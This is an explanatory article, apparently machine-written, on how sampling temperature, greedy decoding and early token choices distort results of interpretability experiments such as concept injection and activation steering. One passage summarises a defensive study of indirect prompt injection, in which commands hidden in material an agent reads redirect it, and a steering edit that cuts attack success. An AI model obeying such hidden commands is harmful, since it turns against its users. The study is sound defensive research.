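# Sampling temperature and random decoding as causes of inconsistent results in interpretability experiments

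## How an intervention experiment works and where chance enters it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between input and output. One standard method is the intervention, in which researchers change a language model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and check whether its text changes. If adding or removing a pattern in the activations changes the text, that pattern probably helps produce the text.

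The same intervention often changes the output on some trials and not on others. Part of this inconsistency may be due to chance, because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two runs on the same input can differ. But an intervention may also have different effects inside the model on different inputs. The question is how much each of these contributes to the inconsistency.

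Here, a trial is one generated response to one prompt under one condition, together with a verdict of success or failure. A condition is one arm of the experiment, such as "with the intervention" or "without it".

### One trial of concept injection

In concept injection, a convenient running example, researchers add a pattern that stands for a known concept, say "bread", to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran the experiment on Anthropic's Claude models, and the best of them succeeded on about 20% of trials.

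The pattern is a steering vector, a direction in activation space that researchers add to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept or behaviour. To make one, Lindsey asked the model to "Tell me about" a word and recorded the activations on the last token (a word or word fragment) before the reply. He then subtracted the average activations for 100 baseline words, which leaves roughly what is specific to the concept. *Latent Introspection* (2026) instead uses pairs of prompts, one that mentions the concept and one that does not. As a simple check, it adds the "cat" vector during generation, and the model starts talking about cats unprompted.

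The trial itself begins with text. The prompt informs the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials, then asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. Software cuts this text into tokens and sends them through the network's layers in order, which makes up one forward pass. At each token position the layers share a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its own results to it. At one chosen layer the experimenter's code replaces

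h with h + αv

where h is the residual stream at that layer, v is the steering vector and α is the strength of the injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study mostly of the openly available model Gemma3-27B, does this at layer 37 of 62 with α = 4, and each vector there has 5,376 entries. The later layers then carry on from the altered numbers as they would from any others.

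The meaning of a steering strength such as α = 4 varies between papers. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the steering vectors keep the length the subtraction gives them, so the same α adds a longer vector for some concepts than for others (though the paper rules out vector length as the explanation for which concepts the model detects). *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) scales every vector to length one and then multiplies it by the typical length of the model's activations at that layer, so α = 4 adds a vector four times as long as a typical activation.

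Experiments also differ in how long the injection lasts. Lindsey switched it on just before the words "Trial 1" in the prompt and left it on while the model wrote, so the vector was present in every forward pass that produced a word of the answer. In *Latent Introspection* the injection stops before the model writes anything.

At the end of the forward pass, the network turns the activations at the last position into logits, one score for each possible next token. A typical vocabulary has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The decoder, which is code outside the network, converts the logits into probabilities, picks one token and appends it to the text. The process repeats with the longer text until the response ends. Lindsey sampled 100 tokens per response.

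In the last step, a second language model, the judge, reads the response and passes or fails it. Lindsey's judge passed a response only if it was coherent and claimed to notice an injected thought before naming the right concept. Some trials fail this strict test even though the injection plainly affected the response. A later edition of the paper, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), gives an example with an "ocean" vector, in which the response denies any injected thought and adds that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

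Grading rules also differ in how they treat incoherent responses. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two very large open models and excluded garbled and off-topic responses from their detection rates. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* counts an incoherent response as a failure. Strong injections often produce garbled text, so the two rules can give noticeably different percentages for the same responses.

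### From logits to a chosen token

The decoder's main setting is the temperature, T, the number by which it divides the logits before it turns them into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T)

where the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. Take an invented vocabulary of three tokens, and suppose that after the question about injected thoughts the logits are 2 for "No", 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "Perhaps".

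| Temperature | "No" | "Yes" | "Perhaps" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

The logits are identical in all three rows. A higher temperature flattens the distribution and a lower one sharpens it, because the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is p_i/p_j = exp((z_i − z_j)/T), which depends only on the gap between their logits and on T. Here the logit for "No" is one point higher than the logit for "Yes", so "No" is 2.7 times as likely at T = 1, 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5 and 1.6 times as likely at T = 2.

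The decoder samples a token by drawing a random number. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, describes this step as a lookup on the line from 0 to 1. Each token covers a stretch of the line as long as its probability, and the decoder picks the token whose stretch contains the random number. At T = 1 in the example, "No" covers 0 to 0.665 and "Yes" covers 0.665 to 0.910. A draw of 0.60 therefore gives "No" and a draw of 0.70 gives "Yes", whereas at T = 0.5 both draws give "No".

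Experimenters have a few other settings to choose:

- Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token and uses no random number; people also call it temperature zero, although the formula breaks down at T = 0 and software has to treat it as a special case.
- Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one and draws from those.
- Top-p sampling does the same with the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
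- The random seed is the starting value of the algorithm that generates the random numbers, so the same seed yields the same sequence of draws.

Published concept-injection experiments do not agree on these settings.

| Experiment | Models | Decoding | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude models | T = 1 for the counts, T = 0 for the transcripts in figures | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | mainly Gemma3-27B | T = 1, top-p 1, top-k 50 | GPT-4.1-mini |
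| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B | T = 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20, fixed seed | Claude 3 Haiku |

A top-p of 1 excludes no tokens, but at 0.8 the decoder drops every token except "No" once "No" alone has 80% of the probability. "Yes" then cannot appear at that step, however many times the experimenter resamples.

### Which steps repeat exactly

For the same tokens, weights and injected vector, the forward pass gives the same probabilities each time, apart from small arithmetic differences that depend on how the hardware and server carry out the sums. Training uses some deliberate randomness, such as setting some activations to zero at random, but Hydari and Iqbal point out that standard inference turns this off. The injection introduces no randomness because it adds the same numbers on every run.

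Suppose a researcher runs one prompt with one steering vector a hundred times. All hundred runs produce the same probabilities for the first token. The runs diverge when the decoder randomly samples a token, and after the first differing token, the model is processing different texts. This variation between responses to the same prompt under the same condition is sampling noise.

Hydari and Iqbal think it is imprecise to call a language model inherently stochastic, since the same model can run with greedy decoding or with sampling. In their demonstration, two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small older model, sample with the same seed and should produce identical text. A fixed seed makes an experiment repeatable, but it does not make the result more precise. Because Lederman and Mahowald fixed their seed, another researcher with the same set-up could in principle recover their responses,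 but each response is still a single draw from many that the model could have produced.

Chance can also enter through the choice of concepts and the judge. Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, and picked the concepts at random from a list of 50 words, so a different selection would have given a somewhat different rate even under greedy decoding. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites both judge noise and temperature sampling as reasons why its rates for single concepts fluctuate.

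Repeated trials can also differ in their prompts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports 100 trials per concept, made up of ten samples for each of ten trial numbers. The ten samples for "Trial 4" differ only in their random draws, but because the trial number is part of the prompt, "Trial 4" and "Trial 5" are slightly different inputs with slightly different forward passes. This difference is mostly trivial for trial numbers 1 to 10, across which concepts keep much the same ranking, but "Trial 30" reliably led the model to report apples.

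### Two readings of a 20% success rate

"It works on 20% of trials" can describe two very different situations. Every prompt might work one time in five. Or one prompt in five might work every time, while the rest never work. (In concept injection a prompt means a concept together with its question, so "bread" and "justice" are different prompts.)

If every prompt works one time in five, the model assigns an intermediate probability to success on each of them, and random sampling determines the outcome of each trial. The same concept, such as "bread", can then succeed on one trial and fail on the next by chance alone. If instead one prompt in five works every time, sampling has no influence on the outcome, and the inconsistency is entirely between inputs. In that case it makes sense to look inside the model for what distinguishes the concepts that work from those that don't.

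With one response per prompt, the two situations look the same, because ten prompts would give about two successes in either case. Sampling each prompt ten times separates them, since one situation gives scores scattered around two out of ten, while the other gives two prompts with ten out of ten and eight with zero. Lindsey's 50 trials on a list of 50 concepts average about one response per concept, so the 20% figure alone cannot show which situation is closer to the truth. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* can distinguish them much better because it has 100 trials per concept, and its rates for single concepts range from 0 to 100%.

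The overall variance of the results doesn't show whether they vary because of random decoding or because the prompts differ, either. A yes-or-no outcome with a 20% success rate has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in both cases. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the total variance into prediction noise, which comes from generating different answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from differences between questions. The 0.16 is all prediction noise if every prompt works one time in five, and all data noise if one prompt in five always works and the others never do. Most real experiments presumably have some of both.

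An intermediate probability is a fact about the model's computation, even though sampling makes individual responses vary. In the three-token example at T = 1, suppose that an injection raises the logit for "Yes" from 1 to 2. The probability of "Yes" as the first word then rises from 24% to 47%. Single responses are unpredictable both before and after the change, so a researcher who looks at only a handful may see nothing but inconsistency, even though the injection had the same effect on the logits in every run. Sampling explains why one response begins with "Yes" and the next with "No", but explaining why the probability is 47% instead of 24%, or why it might be 5% for another concept, requires looking at the activations.

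The success rate also depends on the decoding settings, which the experimenter chooses. Without the injection, lowering the temperature from T = 1 to T = 0.5 would reduce the rate from 24% to 12% with no change inside the model. A success rate from sampled responses therefore describes the model and the decoder together.

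## How temperature changes the measured effect under greedy and sampled decoding

Temperature changes both the size of the measured effect and the noise around it. The same shift in the logits can raise a success rate by 22 percentage points at one temperature and by 12 at another, but leave it unchanged under greedy decoding.

### A yes-or-no answer

Suppose that the model answers "Yes" or "No" in one token and that no other token has a real chance. Let the logit margin be m = z_yes − z_no, so that a negative margin means the model leans towards "No". The formula for turning logits into probabilities then reduces to

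P(yes) = exp(z_yes/T) / (exp(z_yes/T) + exp(z_no/T)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m/T)) = σ(m/T)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 when the margin is zero. If an intervention adds δ to the margin, the probability becomes

P(yes) = σ((m + δ)/T)

Under greedy decoding, the answer is always "Yes" if m + δ is above zero and always "No" if it is below.

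In this example, a prompt has m = −3, a weaker intervention adds 2 to m, and a stronger one adds 3.5. The table gives the rate of "Yes" answers.

| Decoding | No intervention | δ = 2 | δ = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| T = 0.5 | 0.2% | 11.9% | 73.1% |
| T = 1 | 4.7% | 26.9% | 62.2% |
| T = 2 | 18.2% | 37.8% | 56.2% |

The weaker intervention has its largest effect at T = 1 and seems to have none under greedy decoding. The stronger one has its largest effect under greedy decoding and a smaller effect at each higher temperature. So an experimenter can't correct for temperature by assuming that greedy decoding always errs in the same direction. Near the threshold, it can greatly overstate an effect. If m is −0.01 and the intervention adds 0.02, greedy success jumps from 0 to 100%, while the probability of success at T = 1 rises by half a percentage point.

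Adding δ to the margin multiplies the odds, the ratio of P(yes) to P(no), by exp(δ/T) whatever the starting margin. For δ = 2 at T = 1, that is a factor of 7.4. The effect in percentage points, however, depends on the starting margin. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026), whose method adds a fixed set of learned numbers to a model's logits, similarly notes that in longer text the change in a token's probability depends on the words before it.

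Temperature can reweight tokens but never reorder them, as Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*. A prompt with a negative margin stays below 50% "Yes" at every temperature, and only a change to the logits themselves, such as an intervention can produce, will make "Yes" the more likely answer. The researchers studied 1,423 cases in which a small reasoning model had failed a problem at least once. Resampling alone fixed 43% of them. In another 37%, resampling failed at least half the time and some other operation did clearly better, usually one that mixed in the logits of an earlier version of the model.

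How much this matters depends on the size of the margins. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured them in *Readable Before Actionable*, using Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model that had to choose between a weather tool and a calculator. They ran the model on a weather request and copied one component of its activations into a run on an arithmetic request. Copying it at layers 8 to 16 moved the margin by less than one logit and never flipped the choice. Copying it at layers 18 to 22 moved the margin by 28.5 to 38.6 logits and flipped 82–98% of the choices.

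A shift of just under one logit can multiply the odds by up to 2.7 at T = 1, so the lack of flips at the earlier layers doesn't rule out an effect. But sampling probably wouldn't have revealed it either. Copying the whole activation at the later layers moved the margin by 34 to 47 logits, which suggests that the initial margin strongly favored the model's original tool. At a margin of −15, the probability of the other answer is about three in ten million. The choice between T = 1 and greedy decoding matters mainly for prompts whose margin is within a few logits of zero.

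### The same shift on five prompts

Experiments usually use more than one prompt. Suppose five prompts have margins of −4, −3, −2.5, −1.5 and −0.5, and the intervention adds 2 to each.

| Margin before | Margin after | Greedy answer | P(yes) at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −2 | No → No | 1.8% → 11.9% |
| −3 | −1 | No → No | 4.7% → 26.9% |
| −2.5 | −0.5 | No → No | 7.6% → 37.8% |
| −1.5 | 0.5 | No → Yes | 18.2% → 62.2% |
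| −0.5 | 1.5 | No → Yes | 37.8% → 81.8% |
| Average | | 0% → 40% | 14% → 44% |

With greedy decoding, the intervention works on two of the five prompts and fails on the other three, with the same results on every rerun. With sampling at T = 1, it raises the probability of success on all five, but any prompt can succeed on one trial and fail on the next. A researcher using greedy decoding would report that the intervention is inconsistent between prompts, while one using sampling would report that it is inconsistent between trials, even though the internal shift was identical in every case.

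With the intervention on, the variance of the outcomes is nearly the same under greedy decoding (0.24) and at T = 1 (0.25), but its sources differ. Under greedy decoding, all of it comes from differences between prompts (Wang's data noise), while at T = 1 about three quarters comes from sampling (prediction noise). The share of inconsistency attributed to sampling therefore depends partly on the temperature the experimenter picked.

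In this example, the intervention succeeded under greedy decoding on the two prompts that were already closer to the threshold before it was applied. A researcher looking for what those prompts have in common might wrongly conclude that the intervention engages a mechanism on them that it doesn't engage on the others.

Real prompts differ in both the starting point and the shift, and large differences between them remain visible under sampling. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the model detected 55 of the 500 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63. The other 382 had intermediate detection rates, which a single greedy run would have reduced to one success or failure per concept.

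### Why the greedy response is neither the likeliest nor the average one

For responses longer than one token, as most are, the greedy response is a poor guide to the sampled ones, because choosing the most probable token at each step does not always produce the most probable sequence. It is therefore misleading to treat the greedy response as the model's "real" answer and sampled responses as noisy copies of it, as people sometimes do.

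Suppose a model's first token after an injection is "I" with probability 0.6 or "Yes" with probability 0.4. The token after "I" is "don't" (0.4), "notice" (0.35) or "can't" (0.25), and the token after "Yes" is a comma with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding writes "I don't", which has probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, even though the most likely two-token opening is "Yes" with a comma, at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If "Yes" and "I notice" both count as detections, sampling at T = 1 yields a detection 61% of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.35), while greedy decoding never does.

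Even when the greedy response is the most probable one, it can be rare among sampled responses. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares this to tossing a biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time. In a hundred tosses, all heads is more probable than any other particular sequence, yet nearly every run contains several tails. If the top token had a probability of 0.9 at each step of a 100-token response, the length Lindsey sampled, the greedy text would appear about once in 38,000 sampled responses. This does not make greedy decoding wrong, since many of the other responses may mean the same thing, though that is not guaranteed.

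*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares Qwen2-7B's greedy and sampled responses to a school mathematics problem. Manny has paid $60 for ten karate classes, and the question is how many he can miss before the cost per class goes above $10. The greedy response gave the right answer, four, but reached it by subtracting a price in dollars from a number of classes. Of 128 sampled responses, 89% were wrong.

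### Benchmark scores under greedy and sampled decoding

Besides the single karate question, Song and colleagues compared scores on whole benchmarks. They used models from 2023 and 2024 and drew 16 to 128 samples per question at T = 1. The table shows some of the scores.

| Benchmark | Model | Greedy | Average of sampled runs | Gap between best and worst sampled run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing code) | Llama-3-8B | 58.5 | 31.8 | 18.3 |
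| HumanEval | GPT-4-Turbo | 89.6 | 84.1 | 11.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Qwen2-7B | 83.5 | 72.0 | 11.3 |
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | Llama-3-8B | 47.8 | 50.7 | 2.8 |
| MixEval (short answers) | Qwen2-7B | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | Llama-3-8B | 26.8 | 29.2 | 2.8 |

Greedy decoding did better than sampling on most tasks, with AlpacaEval the main exception. The gap was large on code, where one bad token can break a program. The decoding method could also change which model ranked higher. On Arena-Hard, a set of hard technical requests, Qwen2-7B scored slightly higher than Llama-3-8B under greedy decoding (23.7 to 23.5) but lower under sampling (16.1 to 18.4).

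*The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024) found no significant effect of temperature on accuracy when nine models took multiple-choice exams at temperatures from 0 to 1, with ten attempts at each question. In the largest run, GPT-3.5 answered 1,000 questions, and a test for differences between the eleven temperatures gave p = 0.40. This is compatible with the results of Song and colleagues, who also saw some of their smallest gaps on multiple choice.

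Renze and Guven's averages also hide changes in accuracy on individual problems. Temperature had a significant effect on two of their ten exams, one of analytical reasoning and one of mathematics. They found that accuracy on individual problems differed significantly between temperature 0, where a model gets all ten attempts right or all ten wrong, and the higher settings, where the attempts vary. The average over all problems stayed about the same.

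The formula for the yes-or-no answer shows how that can happen. Suppose two prompts have margins of +1 and −1. Their success rates are 73% and 27% at T = 1, and 100% and 0% under greedy decoding, so the average is 50% in both cases. If an intervention adds 0.5 to each margin, the average rises to 60% at T = 1 but doesn't change under greedy decoding, because neither margin changes sign. Two decoding settings can therefore give the same baseline accuracy but different intervention effects, so a flat curve of accuracy against temperature is weak evidence that temperature won't matter in a steering experiment.

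More recent work does not show a general rule either. *EVALOOOP* (2025), which counts how many rounds of writing and summarising code a model can sustain, found an average across 13 models of 6.38 rounds under greedy decoding and 6.37 under sampling. *3DCodeBench* (2026) found no clear difference between temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1 on the two stronger of the three Gemini 3 models it tested. In *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026), Phi-4 had to write out nested expressions so that they could be recovered, and its accuracy fell from 35.7% at temperature 0 to 13.9% at temperature 1. The loss was mostly on hard items. Accuracy on the deepest expressions dropped from 34.6% to 12.7%, while accuracy on expressions of depth two stayed between 53% and 63% across temperatures.

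Sampling can also raise a model's measured performance. *Scrouting* (2026) trained a model to search a code repository and return the files relevant to a task. On 450 test tasks, it found the right files at a rate of 0.11 under greedy decoding and 0.31 with one sample at T = 0.9. Under greedy decoding the model usually returned nothing. Sampling raised the share of tasks on which it gave an answer from 21% to 72%, though those answers were slightly worse. An experimenter who looked only at the greedy runs could easily have concluded that the model lacked the ability. Concept injection is similar in that the model has to commit to a claim it might otherwise withhold.

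### Steering experiments that report both

Few intervention studies report results for both greedy and sampled decoding, but Yu and colleagues do. They studied indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides a command in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. They found a direction in Qwen-2.5-7B's activations that separates instructions from data. Whenever the activation at layer 24 went further along that direction than it did on harmless prompts, they pushed it back. They then measured how often the attack succeeded on 300 cases.

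| Decoding | Attack success without the edit | With the edit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 46.0% | 26.0% | 20.0 points |
| T = 0.3 | 48.4% | 27.5% | 20.9 points |
| T = 0.7 | 52.1% | 29.8% | 22.3 points |

The edit removes about 43% of successful attacks at all three settings. With 300 cases, chance could easily produce the small growth in the absolute reduction. This is reassuring for anyone who has only greedy results. It is also less surprising than the single-prompt example might suggest, because when prompts have a wide spread of margins, some are always close to the threshold, and the share that an intervention pushes across it tracks the average change in probability fairly well. In the five-prompt example too, the average effect is 40 points under greedy decoding, 35 at T = 0.5 and 30 at T = 1. Results for single prompts are far less stable than the average.

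Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, steered the tense and aspect of verbs in two small open models. With greedy decoding and the best settings from a search over layers and strengths, they could impose a chosen tense on 94% and 96% of free-form sentences. They repeated the experiment with top-p sampling at T = 0.7, mainly to see whether it would prevent the garbled text that strong steering causes. They report that sampling had inconsistent effects on both success and garbling, but give no rates for it, so it is hard to tell whether the differences were large or just irregular.

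Only one study has comparable numbers, all at temperatures no higher than 0.7, so it is too early to say that steering effects in general persist when the decoding method changes.

### Standardised effect sizes at low temperature

Many researchers report an effect as a standardised effect size, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual results. This makes studies with different scales comparable. But when those results are repeated responses from a language model, the temperature largely determines the standard deviation.

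Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, used models as stand-ins for human participants. They gave four models the questions from 14 psychology experiments and collected 1,000 responses per set-up, repeating this at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. In most of the experiments, the effect shrank as the temperature rose. At 0.1 and 0.5 they found 12 effect sizes larger than 4, the largest of them 21.6, while none in the human studies exceeded 2. They could not calculate an effect size for some low-temperature runs because every response was the same, which made the standard deviation zero.

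The prompt with m = −3 and δ = 3.5 behaves the same way. Here the standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two conditions' variances.

| Decoding | Rise in success rate | Standard deviation | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 57.5 points | 0.374 | 1.5 |
| T = 0.5 | 72.9 points | 0.315 | 2.3 |
| T = 0.1 | 99.3 points | 0.058 | 17.2 |
| Greedy | 100 points | 0 | undefined |

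When the temperature falls from T = 1 to T = 0.1, the rise in the success rate less than doubles, but the standardised effect grows more than elevenfold. Nearly all of that growth comes from the shrinking standard deviation in the denominator. The standardised effect grows much less when the standard deviation includes differences between prompts, since these do not vanish at low temperature. For the five prompts above, it rises from 0.7 at T = 1 to 1.2 under greedy decoding.

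Lowering the temperature can also reverse an effect. In three cases, Saynova and colleagues saw a significant positive effect become a significant negative one at another temperature. Their questions had several answer options on a scale, and a low temperature moves the average answer towards the most probable option, even if most of the probability lies to one side of that option. A yes-or-no answer with a fixed δ could not reverse in this way, because a positive δ raises P(yes) at every temperature above zero.

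### The case for each setting

Most recent steering papers use greedy decoding, and most do so to ensure that changes in behaviour come from the intervention and not from sampling variance. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) gives this reason, and *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026) argues that random decoding can obscure what caused a change in performance. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), the researchers also run the steering code with its strength set to zero to check that their set-up reproduces the original responses.

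If greedy responses to the same prompt differ with and without an intervention, the intervention is almost certainly the cause, although small arithmetic differences between runs can also change the response. Identical greedy responses don't rule out an effect, because the probabilities can shift a lot without changing which answer is most likely. In *Latent Introspection*, for instance, "no" remains the most likely answer even though the internal signal of an injection is strong. You also can't tell from a changed response whether the margin between the answers moved by 20 logits or by 0.02.

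Saving compute is a stronger argument for greedy decoding than attribution is. One response per prompt is enough, so testing 500 concepts takes 500 responses, whereas *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* needed 50,000 for each setting. *Fusion Steering* (2025) argues that stable scores also make it easier to tune an intervention, and Klerings and colleagues had to search every layer and more than a dozen strengths. Greedy decoding does not always save compute, however. *3DCodeBench* found that one of the smaller Gemini models produced far more reasoning text at temperature 0, about 63,000 tokens per task. A search that uses greedy decoding can also discard a good setting, because an intervention that adds 2 to every margin scores zero if all the prompts start below −2.

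The main argument for sampling is that people mostly use these models with sampling switched on, so a claim about how often an intervention works in practice should be tested at the temperature used in practice. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue for sampling most forcefully in *Stochastic CHAOS*. They argue that a language model defines a distribution over responses, and that one canonical response per prompt hides how often the model fails, including rare unsafe outputs. If a model gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time, a greedy run will normally miss it, so a greedy test of an intervention meant to prevent such answers would find nothing to prevent. Joshi and colleagues ask only for what they call distributional reproducibility, in which repeated experiments find the same frequencies even though the individual responses differ. That seems the more useful standard for steering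 experiments, though it requires more than one sample per prompt.

The best sampling temperature is less obvious. Aboulalaâ recommends T = 1 with no tokens excluded for anyone who wants to study the model's own distribution, because only this setting samples from that distribution exactly. The drawback is that the model will sometimes pick a very unlikely token, because there are so many of them. If these tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token response is almost certain to contain at least one, and the model then has to continue from it. Lower temperatures and top-p sampling avoid this, but the experiment then measures a distribution the experimenter has altered.

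Islah and colleagues use greedy decoding to check a mechanism and sampling at T = 0.6 to imitate deployment. This division makes sense for most intervention experiments, because greedy decoding is enough to test whether an intervention can change the preferred response, but measuring how often it changes the response a user would see requires sampling. Rates from the two kinds of decoding should not be compared with each other. *UniSteer* (2026), a paper on a steering method, scores one of its five benchmarks at T = 1 and the other four at temperature 0, so an effect on the first is a different quantity from an effect on the others.

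The same caution applies to the published concept-injection rates. On a prompt where the injection leaves the margin at −1, the model would answer "Yes" 27% of the time with Lindsey's settings and never with Lederman and Mahowald's. Lederman and Mahowald use T = 0.7 and a top-p limit of 0.8. At that temperature, "No" has 81% of the probability, so top-p sampling excludes "Yes".

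## How one sampled word can decide a whole response

Every sampled token becomes input for the next step. If the response to a concept injection opens with "Yes", the model computes all later probabilities from text in which it has already claimed a detection. One early draw can therefore decide whether the response reports a detection, while most later draws only change the wording.

### A tree with one important draw

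Suppose that a response opens with "Yes" with probability 0.3 and with "I" otherwise. After "Yes" it succeeds 90% of the time, and after "I" only 5% of the time. The overall success rate is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305

The variance of a single trial is 0.305 × 0.695 = 0.212. Once the first word is known, the average remaining variance is 0.3 × (0.9 × 0.1) + 0.7 × (0.05 × 0.95) = 0.060. The first word therefore accounts for about 72% of the variance, and the later words account for the rest. Someone who guesses the more likely outcome is right 69.5% of the time before seeing the first word and 93.5% of the time after.

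The effect of an intervention then depends heavily on where in the response it acts. Suppose one intervention raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 at the first token, which multiplies the odds of "Yes" by 2.7 at T = 1. Another doesn't change the first token's probabilities but multiplies the odds of success after that token by 2.7, whichever word was sampled.

| Intervention | Opens with "Yes" | Success after "Yes" | Success after "I" | Overall success |
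|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 90% | 5% | 30.5% |
| First token only | 53.8% | 90% | 5% | 50.7% |
| Later tokens only | 30% | 96.1% | 12.5% | 37.6% |

A push of the same size gains 20 points at the first token and 7 points after it.

### Finding the forks by resampling

In real responses nobody knows in advance which draws matter. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, introduced a way to find them, which they call forking paths analysis. They start from one response, usually the greedy one. At each token they list the alternatives that had at least a 5% chance, put each alternative in place of the original token, and let the model finish the text 30 times. A second model extracts the final answers. The distribution of answers at position t is then

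o_t = Σ p(w) × o_{t,w}

where the sum runs over the possible tokens w, p(w) is the probability of w given the text so far, and o_{t,w} is the distribution of final answers after w. In the tree above, this is the sum that gave 0.305. A statistical model then looks for positions where o_t changes abruptly.

The researchers applied this to GPT-3.5, using about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. In one question, the model had to identify an actress by her date of birth. For the first 33 tokens, the most common answer among the resampled responses was Robin Tunney, which is correct. At token 34 the greedy response named Mia Sara, and from there nearly every continuation gave her as the answer. In a physics question, the greedy response began its numerical answer with "9", which had a probability of 54%, and gave 9.8. The correct answer was 8.9, and "8" had a probability of 29%. Some forks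 were at less obvious places. In a word problem about electricity costs, the most common final answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis or wrote "by".

Many responses had no such fork. The share of questions with at least one abrupt change ranged from 0% on a coin-flip task to 63% on a task that required joining the last letters of four names. For the mathematics and general-knowledge tasks, it was between 27% and 43%. Where the analysis found no change, the same answer had usually been the most likely from start to finish.

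Thirty continuations give only a rough estimate of each distribution, so some of the change from token to token is sampling noise. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) measured this noise by resampling up to 1,000 times per token on two multiple-choice questions and 200 times per position on a hundred questions, using two 8-billion-parameter models. With 20 samples, the curve of answers over the course of the response is jagged and it is hard to tell by eye which jumps are real, while with 1,000 it is mostly smooth apart from sharp changes at a few positions. The differences between repeated estimates were within about 2% of what independent random draws would produce. So most tokens have little effect on the outcome, and an experimenter who takes few samples will see many forks that are not real.

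Both models are small and all the questions were multiple choice, so longer open-ended responses may behave differently. An AI agent did the research and wrote the first draft under human direction, which is a reason to want an independent replication, though the statistical result matches theory.

### Steering before and after a fork

If an early token can settle the outcome, steering should work better before that token than after it. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model, in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* They chose four questions from sets of school mathematics, algebra and graduate-level science. The model was undecided on each question, giving its most common answer in only four to six of ten responses.

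To make a steering vector for a given answer, they averaged the activations from 500 responses that ended in that answer, then subtracted the average activations from 500 responses that ended in a different one. They then took one response, cut it off at each token in turn, and generated ten continuations from each cut with the vector added from that point on. They measured steering success as the share of steered continuations that reached the target answer, minus the share that would have reached it without steering.

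The correct answer to one question, about the profit or loss on a book, is a 3% profit, but the response gave a 3% loss. Steering towards the correct answer worked fairly well up to token 114, where the word "loss" appeared. After that, steering success dropped to almost zero. Across the tokens of this response, steering success correlated with the unsteered probability of the target answer at R = 0.57, with both on logarithmic scales. The average correlation over the four questions was 0.64.

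Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best while the model has not yet committed to an answer. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, although the drop at "loss" is striking. Neighbouring tokens share most of their preceding text, so a single drop halfway through a response can produce much of the correlation. Steering success is also measured in percentage points, and at T = 1 a shift of two logits adds 46 points to an answer with a probability of 27% but only 6 to one with a probability of 1%. Steering success would therefore fall after a fork even if the vector moved the logits by the same amount as before. Comparing odds would show whether steering becomes weaker, but ten continuations per token are too few for that when most of them fail.

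The same paper gives some evidence that Llama's activations contain information about its final answer before it writes that answer. On ten algebra questions, a linear predictor estimated the distribution of final answers from Llama's activations at each token with an error of 0.11. The same kind of predictor had an error of 0.19 when given the activations of Gemma-2 2B, another small model, reading the same text. The text so far therefore carries much of the information, but Llama's own activations seem to contain more.

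Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, also predicted outcomes early, on a far larger scale. They generated 1.4 million steered responses from three small models, covering 150 concepts, and sorted them by whether the steering was too little, successful or too much. A classifier that used activations from no later than the sixth generated token scored around 0.7, where 1 is perfect, on concepts it had not seen in training. This score doesn't show that the first six draws decide the outcome, because the classifier also had information about the steering vector, and some concepts are easier to steer towards than others.

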